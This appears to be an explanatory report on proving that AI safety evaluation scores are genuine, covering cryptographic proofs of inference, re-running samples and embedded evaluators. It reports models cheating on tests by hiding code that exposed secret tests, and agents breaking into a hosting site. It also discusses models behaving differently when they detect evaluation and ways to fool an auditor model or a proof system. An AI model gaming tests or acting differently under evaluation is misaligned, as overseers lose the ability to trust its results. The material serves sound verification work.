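Proof systems cannot easily handle floating-point numbers. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) explains that builders replace them with fixed-point numbers, which are made up of a whole number and a scale factor. With a scale of 256, for example, the weight 0.37 is stored as 95, since 0.37 × 256 = 94.72, which rounds to 95. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result with a scale of 65,536, so the model has to divide by 256 and round before it continues. The builder must specify every rounding, and Solberg's version also specifies how the model normalises its values and picks each token.

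The system then does its arithmetic modulo a prime number p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The possible remainders form a finite field. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433, a little under 2³¹. Fields are useful because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so a verifier who compares them at one random point will almost certainly notice a difference.

Developers of proof systems once had to choose between general-purpose circuits, which were slow, and protocols made for one family of models. For instance, zkCNN could not prove the outputs of language models, and the later zkLLM, built for language models, did not support convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues found that a standard set of models used only 61 different operations, so they built a small proof for each operation and a compiler that joins them. A new model is therefore easier to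 support if its operations already have proofs.

### Checking a matrix product

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so a proof system needs a cheap way to check a product. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found one in the 1970s. Suppose a prover claims that AB = C for

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random vector r, say (2, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

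Br = (28, 38)
A(Br) = (104, 236)
Cr = (104, 236)

The results match. If the prover had written 44 instead of 43, Cr would have been (104, 238), and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

To see how often a false product could pass, let D be the difference between the claimed matrix and the true one. The verifier accepts only if Dr = 0. If the claim is false, some row of D has an entry that is not zero. Call that row (d₁, d₂) and suppose d₁ ≠ 0. The row gives zero only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0, and for any choice of r₂, exactly one of the p possible values of r₁ satisfies this. Therefore

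Pr[a false product passes] ≤ 1/p

which is about one in two billion for Sable's prime. Repeating the check k times with new vectors lowers the bound to 1/pᵏ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs about 50 million multiplications, while the ordinary method of computing the product needs 69 billion.

The prover must commit to C before learning r. A prover who knew that r would be (2, 3) could change the second row of C from (43, 50) to the incorrect (46, 48) and still pass the check, because 46 × 2 + 48 × 3 is also 236. In several of the attacks described below, the prover can predict or influence the verifier's random choices.

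Freivalds' check has a drawback for closed models, which is that the verifier must hold all three matrices, and one of them contains the weights. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, removes this need. It treats each matrix as a polynomial that gives the entries when x (the row) and y (the column) are 0 or 1:

A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

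For example, A(1, 0) = 3, the entry in the second row and first column of A. The polynomials also have values at other points, and the rule for multiplying matrices becomes an equation that holds at all of them:

C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y)

The verifier picks a random point, say x = 2 and y = 3, where the prover's claimed C gives 100. The prover now has to show that the right-hand side is also 100. It sends a polynomial in one variable,

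g(k) = A(2, k)·B(k, 3) = 40 + 18k + 2k²

and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. To make sure that g is the right polynomial, the verifier picks another random number, say k = 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. It then needs only A(2, 4), which is 9, and B(4, 3), which is 16. Since 9 × 16 = 144, the verifier accepts. It has used one number from each matrix's polynomial instead of the matrices themselves.

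If the claimed C had 44 in place of 43, it would give 96 at the same point. The prover would have to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 96. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false one would pass the last check with probability at most 2/p. The false C could also agree with the true one at the verifier's first point, again with probability at most 2/p, so the total error is at most 4/p.

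Matrices with 2ˡ rows and columns need l rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left in the sum. The bound becomes 4l/p. For 4,096 rows and columns, l is 12 and the bound is about one in 44 million. This is too high when a cheating prover can retry many times, so Sable draws these random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

In a real model, the left-hand matrix holds intermediate values from the previous layer, which the verifier does not have either. The prover therefore works backwards, layer by layer. It starts with a claim about the model's output and uses sumcheck to replace it with a claim about the previous layer's output and another about the weights. At the first layer, the verifier can check the claim about the prompt directly. The prover uses its commitment to prove the claims about the weights.

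### Softmax and other non-linear steps

Between matrix products, a model applies functions that are hard to express using only sums and products. One is softmax, which uses exponentials and a division to turn a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers determine how much attention the model gives each earlier token.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. A common method subtracts the higher score from both, which gives 0 and −1, and then takes exponentials. The prover looks these up in a public table instead of calculating them. The table stores each exponential multiplied by 256 and rounded to a whole number, so it contains (0, 256) and (−1, 94), since e⁻¹ is about 0.368. The two stored values add up to 350, so the first token's share is 256 × 256 / 350, rounded down to 187. Dividing by 256 gives 0.730, close to the exact value of 0.731.

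The prover supports the division by giving a quotient and a remainder:

65,536 = 187 × 350 + 86

The proof must show that this equation holds and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 350. A lookup in a table of permitted values can also show that the remainder is in this range.

A language model may need billions of lookups, so provers check them all together. One widely used method, LogUp, first combines each input and output into a single number with the help of a random multiplier. Call the numbers that the prover looked up a₁, a₂ and so on, and the numbers in the table t₁, t₂ and so on. The prover states how many times mⱼ it used each table entry, and the verifier checks at a random X that

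Σ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

If the prover used a number that is not in the table, the left side has a term that no term on the right can cancel, so the two sides will almost certainly differ at a random X.

### From a dialogue to a proof anyone can check

In the matrix example, the verifier needed the value 16 from the weight matrix B. The prover could lie about this value, so the verifier requires a polynomial commitment. It fixes the data in advance, as an ordinary commitment does, and also lets the prover reveal the polynomial's value at a single point and show that the value is correct. If all 500 proofs in an evaluation refer to the same commitment, they are all about the same weights.

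A verifier who does not need the weights may still learn something about them. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a few values calculated from the weights, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends the current version of Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights with random masks.

As described so far, the verifier chooses its random numbers while exchanging messages with the prover. The exchange convinces only the verifier, because an outsider cannot rule out that the two agreed on the numbers in advance. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which uses similar techniques to prove how a developer trained a model, mentions an earlier interactive system whose auditor had to stay online throughout and received no proof it could show to others.

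In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove the dialogue. The prover hashes the statement and all its messages so far, and uses the hash as the verifier's next random number. In the matrix example, k = 4 would come from hashing the commitment, the claimed result and the polynomial g. A prover who altered g would get a different k. Anyone can recalculate the hashes later, so the developer can publish the proof as a file next to the score.

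However, the prover can make many attempts in private and publish only one that works. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of a service. Song's system checks random samples of the computation, and a provider that faked half of the work would pass 105 checks with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹.

### Proving the score as well as the answers

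A proof for each answer does not establish the score if the answers stay hidden. For the refusal test with 500 prompts, the full statement would be that there are weights W, data D and answers y₁ to y₅₀₀ such that

H(W) = h₁ and H(D) = h₂
yᵢ = F(W, xᵢ, sᵢ) for every prompt xᵢ in D
R = (S(y₁) + … + S(y₅₀₀)) / 500

Here F is the integer model, sᵢ is the seed for prompt i, and S returns 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The two hashes, R, F and S are public. Without the first line, the developer could answer the hardest prompts with a more cautious model or replace them with easier ones. Without the last line, it could prove every answer and still report a false average.

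Publishing only the hash h₂ keeps the prompts secret, but South and colleagues note that readers learn nothing from a score on a secret benchmark alone. They suggest that a regulator or company could run a private benchmark as a common standard, or that the benchmark's owner could publish further proofs about its contents. An outside evaluator who publishes h₂ before the test would also prevent the developer from choosing convenient prompts.

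The statement also has to cover everything that happens to a prompt before it reaches the model. South and colleagues assume a public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and give the model text already split this way. Commercial services also add hidden instructions and formatting. Song includes these in the commitment, along with the tokenizer and the rule for choosing each output token.

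According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as if it were complete. If a model writes "I can't help with that" and then explains how to do it anyway, a developer could keep only the first sentence and count the reply as a refusal. Sable's proofs also cover the rule that decides when the model stops.

Correct scoring is much harder to prove for some benchmarks than for others. A multiple-choice test only needs a comparison between each answer and the correct one. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, runs the code that the model writes, so a private score would require a proof that the code ran correctly as well as a proof of every token in order. South and colleagues demonstrated the proof of the model's output on a small sample, but did not build a private proof of the results. If a second language model judges the answers, the developer must prove that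 model's inferences too, whereas a human judge could only sign each decision.

*zkLLMPoT* includes a scoring function in its circuit and reuses the same circuit for audits of fairness and safety. The experiments used artificial numbers, so they measured the resources such an audit requires and did not assess any model's safety.

### How a false result could pass

According to Chen and colleagues, a proof is trustworthy only if the cryptographic protocol is secure and the equations represent the model correctly. A mistake in the equations can be hard to notice because honest proofs still pass.

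One such mistake comes from working modulo p. If p were 97, the false statement 8 × 13 = 7 would pass, because 104 and 7 have the same remainder. Sable's prime is much larger, just under 2³¹, but the numbers in a language model can come close to it. Adding up 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can give 2²⁹, and the sum in a softmax over 2²⁰ tokens can reach 2³⁰. Adding up four times as many products could exceed p, and a dishonest prover could then replace the true result with another that has the same remainder. To prevent this, Solberg sets limits on the numbers in every equation and proves that, within these limits, an equation that holds modulo p also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

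The lookup check can fail in the same way. If a prover uses a false table entry exactly p times, its terms add up to p/(X − a), which is 0 modulo p, so the entry disappears from the equation. A small model makes too few lookups for this to happen, but Solberg calculates that running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

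A builder may also leave out a constraint. In the softmax example, suppose the circuit contains the division but does not check the size of the remainder. The prover could then claim a quotient of 50 instead of 187, because

65,536 = 50 × 350 + 48,036

is also true. By choosing such quotients, a developer could change which words the model attends to and steer it towards a refusal. The proof would pass, and it would even refer to the correct weights. Testing with honest proofs would not reveal the problem, since the software always calculates the proper remainder.

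Attackers have also exploited simpler errors than subtle missing constraints. zkSecurity, a firm that audits proof systems, reports that the first two known exploits of proof circuits in live use happened because the operators had skipped the last step of setting up the verifier. Well-meaning hackers used one of the flaws to take about $1.5 million, and the other cost its victim 5 ether (a cryptocurrency). The circuits belonged to blockchain applications, but someone setting up a verifier for safety scores could make the same kind of error.

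Programmers can also implement the Fiat–Shamir method incorrectly. If the hash leaves out the statement, a prover can change the statement, including the score, without changing the random numbers that the proof has to match. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes a real verifier that calculated its final random number incorrectly, which made its proofs unsound. According to the paper, programmers often introduce such deviations to make the software faster.

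Even a correct implementation relies on an assumption about the hash function. Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function whose outputs are random and unpredictable until queried. Sable's soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ depends on this assumption. Real hash functions are public programs, and *How to Prove False Statements* (Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this. The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) explains the attack for non-specialists.

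They attacked a standard protocol based on GKR, which checks a computation layer by layer with sumcheck, much like the method above. The verifier's random numbers come from a public hash function, so a circuit can calculate them too. The researchers designed a circuit that does this and adjusts its values so that the errors cancel at those points, just as the false row (46, 48) passed when r was (2, 3). They showed that such a circuit exists for every hash function. They also showed how to turn any circuit into one that gives the same outputs for all inputs, but for which a cheat can "prove" any output.

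*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes the paper as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks. It notes that researchers have published dozens of papers on failures of Fiat–Shamir since 1986, all in strange situations, and that the new one is only slightly less contrived. However, it says the attack rules out a general proof that the method is secure. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, are looking for a version that would remain secure with a real hash function.

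The attack seems unlikely to threaten an evaluation if everyone can inspect the circuit. A dishonest developer would have to build the hash function into the model's architecture or the scorer, where it would look out of place in a standard language model. It would be safer for a regulator to set the circuit and let the developer supply only the weights. Song wants to hide details of the architecture as well, which could make inspection harder.

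Researchers can rule out some errors by proving their protocol secure in Lean, as the FlashProve team did. However, the proof covers only the protocol as written in Lean. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team does not promise that the three match. A person also has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the intended claims. Song labels each claim in *FlashProve-Next* as proved in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured or open, and lists a full proof of zero-knowledge for the newest version of the prover as open.

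FlashProve has no formal proof that its prover software is correct. This matters less for soundness, since a correct verifier rejects false proofs whatever program made them, but a bug in the prover could still leak the weights. FlashProve provides two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, and shows that the Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but an attacker would look for an untested proof that the C++ verifier wrongly accepts. A regulator who doubted an important score could therefore recheck it with the Lean verifier.

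## The case for re-running samples and admitting auditors

A zero-knowledge proof is useful when the verifier isn't allowed to see the weights, but some verifiers are. A regulator could hold a guarded copy of the model or send staff into the developer's building. The regulator can then load the committed weights, repeat part of the test and compare the answers. The model runs on ordinary GPUs in its usual number format, so nobody has to build a circuit for it. Checking a sample takes a fraction of the compute used in the original run, whereas a full proof takes many times more compute than the run it covers.

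Supporters of this view accept a weaker guarantee than a proof gives, because they think it is enough to make cheating a bad bet. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. This is someone who cheats only if they expect to stay hidden. Such a developer has no reason to cheat if

p × L > G

where p is the probability of getting caught, L is the loss that would follow and G is the gain from cheating. If a false safety score were worth $10 million and exposure would cost $100 million, any p above 10% would be enough. A proof that fails once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts offers far more certainty than this regulator needs.

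### Repeating the run

In re-execution, a second party, the checker, repeats the developer's computation. The developer first commits to the weights, code, prompts, seeds and transcripts. The checker then chooses at random which answers to repeat, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could falsify the others without being caught. The checker runs the committed model on the recorded inputs and compares its output with the transcript. To avoid mismatches from rounding, the two parties have to agree on the hardware or on a fixed order of arithmetic.

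The checker may not trust its own GPUs, which are too complex to inspect fully. The MIRI paper proposes giving the GPUs only the inputs and keeping the developer's claimed output on a small, secure computer, so a hacked GPU cannot fake a match with an output it never received.

A developer who cannot produce a record matching its hash fails the check outright. When the record matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the right response is less clear, because the developer may have used another model or misreported the settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If a cheating developer can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the threat of exposure deters cheating much less, but a regulator who treats every malfunction as fraud will punish honest developers. The paper recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary malfunctions look like, and agreeing on the steps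 of an investigation.

If two machines disagree, a referee can find out which is wrong without repeating the whole run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that blockchain systems already use. The referee asks both machines for their values at the halfway point. If the values match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. Repeating this narrows a run of a million steps to a single disputed step in about 20 rounds, and the referee recomputes only that step. The method works as long as at least one machine is honest.

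### Activation fingerprints

Generating text is slow because a model writes one token at a time. A checker who already has the finished answer can run the whole text through the model at once, which uses a GPU much more efficiently. TOPLOC, a system built by Ong and colleagues, checks answers this way.

While the model generates an answer, the provider's software records some of its activations, the intermediate values it calculates to produce each token. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values from the last layer, because rounding affects the largest values least. It encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The polynomial and a little extra data for decoding form a fingerprint of 258 bytes. A record of 500 answers, each 320 tokens long, would need about 1.3 megabytes. For Llama 3.1 8B, storing every value from the last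 layer for the same answers would take about 1.3 gigabytes.

The checker, who needs the weights, recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. TOPLOC allows for rounding errors, but rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. In the experiments, honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but the tests covered only a few models and fairly obvious changes.

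Ong and colleagues expect TOPLOC to have more trouble detecting subtle changes, such as a small edit to the prompt or a little extra training, either of which might make a model refuse more often. It also has difficulty distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic unless the provider and the checker use the same set-up.

A more serious gap is that a provider can generate the answer with a cheaper model, then pass the text through the committed model to get valid fingerprints. A developer could do the same with refusals written by hand. The fingerprints would prove only that the committed model had processed the text.

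A checker with the weights can look for this by calculating how likely each token was. Under greedy decoding, every token should be the model's first choice, apart from near-ties. Under random sampling, the provider can claim that any possible token came up by chance, as Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. Fixing the seed in advance rules out most such claims. Pal and colleagues also suggest a zero-knowledge proof for the sampling step alone, which involves so little computation that the proof would require little as well.

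Their own method can detect very small changes to a model. A user hides three known tokens at random positions in a prompt, encrypts it, and compares the model's output scores for those tokens with a list prepared in advance. After one extra training step on a single text, the scores differed by at least 471 on the researchers' scale, while rounding accounted for at most 11. But the provider must run the model on encrypted prompts, which is slow, and the method assumes public weights.

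### Opening random parts of a computation

With sampled openings, the checker does not need the whole model. In the scheme of Anchuri and colleagues, the checker starts with a commitment to the weights. The provider runs the model and uses a Merkle tree to commit to the trace, which consists of all the activations from that run. The checker then picks one value in the output and a random path back through the layers to the input. For each value on the path, the provider reveals the values and weights that produced it, and the checker tests whether

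aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the value on the path, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is the model's non-linear function. Following the path to the input matters because two similar models may differ only in their later layers, and a check on one random value in an early layer would often miss the substitution.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference with the same model, about 67,000 times as long. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. However, the provider sends more data, about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and the data include some of the weights. A developer who wanted to keep a closed model secret would therefore have to limit the number of checks or add some zero-knowledge protection.

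The comparison is also between an exact proof and a much weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues show that their test can catch a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits honestly to that model's trace. They compared Llama-2-7B's chat version with its base version and found measurable differences on every path they tested. They also tried to forge traces by optimising the activations to fit a false output. None of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

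A cleverer cheat might alter only one value in a layer. If the layer has 4,096 values, as many layers in Llama-2-7B do, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the altered one. The checker would need about 12,300 independent paths for a 95% chance of finding it. The researchers leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

### How many answers to check

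A checker who re-runs whole answers can calculate the odds more simply. Let f be the share of answers that the developer falsified and m the number that the checker repeats. Each re-run misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, so

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If a developer falsifies 5% of the answers and a checker re-runs 60 at random, the chance of missing every falsified answer is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so the checker has about a 95% chance of catching the developer. This chance hardly depends on the total number of answers, so 60 re-runs work about as well for a million answers as for 500.

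Fraud is harder to catch when a developer needs only a few false answers to reach a pass mark. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse 98% of 500 harmful prompts, and the model refused 487, or 97.4%. The developer can reach the required 490 by falsifying three answers. That makes f 0.6%, and 60 re-runs would catch the fraud only about 30% of the time. Even a checker who never repeats a prompt needs 316 re-runs for a 95% chance of finding one of the three. If the developer were one refusal short, the checker would need 475.

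For a short test, the checker can repeat every answer instead of a sample, at about the cost of the original run. Sampling saves more when there are many answers and a cheat must falsify a large share of them to profit. In such cases, Anchuri and colleagues argue, a provider who routinely substitutes a cheaper model will eventually get caught. Sampling is less suitable for a long, expensive evaluation with a pass mark, where a regulator would have to rely on heavy penalties. With a 30% chance of detection, the loss from being caught must be more than 3.3 times the gain from cheating to deter it.

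### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, where they could hash the weights and run the test themselves without taking a copy away. They can investigate anything suspicious, including problems the test's designers didn't anticipate. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

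Anthropic began giving independent evaluators this access in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has started to receive it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can have some details removed, such as customer data and parts of the model's architecture.

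Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group, so Accenture's independence is open to question. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

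OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access may include model checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with staff. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and chooses which employees they meet. It can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements describe several of these restrictions.

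Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its findings, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that evidence is missing, but they could not judge it themselves.

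These assessments go beyond certifying a score. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. A cryptographic proof could not show how well those tests work. Both companies' programmes are voluntary, but Illinois will require audits from 2028.

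Human evaluators also have limited time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

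### An auditor in a box

One proposal is an "auditor in a box", an open-weight language model that runs inside a TEE and checks the developer's private records without letting them leave the building. The developer and the evaluator first sign a plan that specifies the data, the model's instructions and the permitted output. The TEE attests that it is running this plan, and the developer sends it encrypted records. If the plan allows only one yes-or-no answer a week, the box can reveal at most 52 bits a year.

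For a refusal test, the model could read all 500 transcripts and check whether each answer the developer counted as a refusal was one. A public prototype already runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE. The MIRI paper includes a similar component, in which AI inspectors screen re-run work for forbidden uses.

Both sides can inspect an open model, but a developer who wants to cheat can also experiment on its own copy until it finds text that makes the model approve any records containing it, and then hide that text in its records. The model may also raise false alarms, which the developer could appeal by supplying more evidence to the box. A public log of failed appeals would expose anyone who kept submitting small variations until one passed.

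The box cannot detect whether the developer has left something out of the records. An embedded evaluator could help by choosing the questions, connecting the box to the developer's real systems, and returning periodically to check that it is still connected. The box would handle the routine reading between visits. Its secrecy and attestations would still depend on the TEE.

### Parties with no one to trust in common

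Advocates of cryptographic proofs reply that a re-run convinces only people who trust whoever carried it out, and rival companies and states may have no auditor they all trust. For example, the American and Chinese governments might each reject an inspector the other chose, and neither would hand over a leading model's weights. They could check a proof without an inspector or a copy of the weights.

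*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* deals with rival states and rules out relying on a chip that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

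The paper still favours re-execution for now. It proposes putting at least three separate computers in a sealed area of the developer's data centre: one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each repeats the sampled work, and a result leaves the area only if they all agree. Optical splitters, which are little more than fused strands of glass, copy every outgoing message to both the developer and the verifier. The two need to inspect the splitters together but do not have to trust each other's processors.

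This arrangement requires guards, sensors and regular inspections. It can also leak information, since a malicious computer could signal one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer and blocking the result. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

The paper's second choice is to replace the sealed area with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. Both versions check random samples of the committed records, so the version with proofs would be just as likely to miss three false answers among 500. The developer would have to prove every answer to rule out false ones.

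## The objection that a genuine result can come from a poor test

A signed record, a proof or a successful re-run can establish that R = Score(Run(W, C, D, s)). But people who read a safety score usually want to know how the model will behave with real users, and sceptics think the inference from the score to that behaviour is the weak step. If a developer's 98% came from prompts that no attacker would use, a proof of the 98% gives readers no more evidence of safety than the bare number did.

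The proof could even do harm. A customer or minister who sees "cryptographically verified" beside a score may think the model itself has been verified, when the proof covers only a computation. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that audits can enable fairwashing, or making an unfair system look fair. A sound signature might help a company do this more convincingly with a weak test.

### Errors in the test

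Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from the organisations that published the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each problem. The model gets a description of a bug and a copy of the code, and its fix must pass hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One of these problems required a function called get_annotation, but the description did not include that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

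The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, so a model that failed only these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Developers were therefore comparing models in a range where faults in the test could matter as much as ability.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In an automated review with human oversight, 200 of the 731 public tasks were judged broken, and a panel of engineers put the number at 249. Some tests were too strict, while others were so lax that incomplete fixes passed. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The lower count leaves 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken ones.

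FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. The research institute Epoch AI developed the test with funding from OpenAI. It keeps nearly all the problems private, though OpenAI has access to some of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released that June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI fixed 135 and removed 12.

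Binding does not solve any of these problems, because H(D) commits to an answer key whether or not the key is correct. An attested score on the first version of FrontierMath would still pass every check today. These tests measure ability, but safety tests can contain the same mistakes, and OpenAI says that results from such tests inform its decisions about safety and release.

### Test questions in the training data

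Contamination happens when a model trains on material from the test. SWE-bench problems come from public code that many AI developers also use for training. To find out what other models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini needed only a problem's ID to recite the description and the correct code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not specify.

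Contamination also affects tests of dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Contamination could have made GPT-6 Astra look more dangerous than it was, but in a refusal test it would make a model look safer, since a developer could train the model to refuse the 500 prompts and little else.

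A proof of inference shows that W gave the recorded answers, but not how the developer produced W. A proof of training, like the one in *zkLLMPoT*, could in principle show which data the developer used. The proof would still have to rule out paraphrases of the test questions, which are much harder to find than exact copies.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.9% on MMLU with no examples in the prompt. The researchers attribute the difference between this and a published score of 66.7%, which used five worked examples in the prompt, to prompting.

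Developers have a strong incentive to find good prompts for MMLU, because a high score helps sell the model. In a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a low score is reassuring, and a developer can get one by stopping after a few poor prompts. The attestation would show that C was the agreed code, but not what the model would have done under a better C.

Prompts that work for one model can also fail on another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a conversation came from a test, and found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on others. The harness also affects results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports one additional failure for every 14 cases under one simple harness design.

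### The choice of scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. For example, in its trial submissions it hid code that revealed a task's secret tests. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

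| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

At 40 hours a week, the results range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks of skilled work. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. All three come from the same set of runs, and a TEE could produce a genuine signature for any of them.

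The rule sometimes matters less. Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, and marking them wrong lowered the score only from 83.97% to 83.73%.

### Evaluation awareness

The failures above come from the questions, the prompts or the scoring. A model can also pass a carefully made test and behave differently afterwards with the same weights, because its replies also depend on the input. If test prompts share features that real requests lack, such as exam-style wording, a model may respond to those features. A proof that the tested weights W are also the weights in use would be correct but would not reveal the difference in behaviour.

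Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as

ED = P_T − P_D

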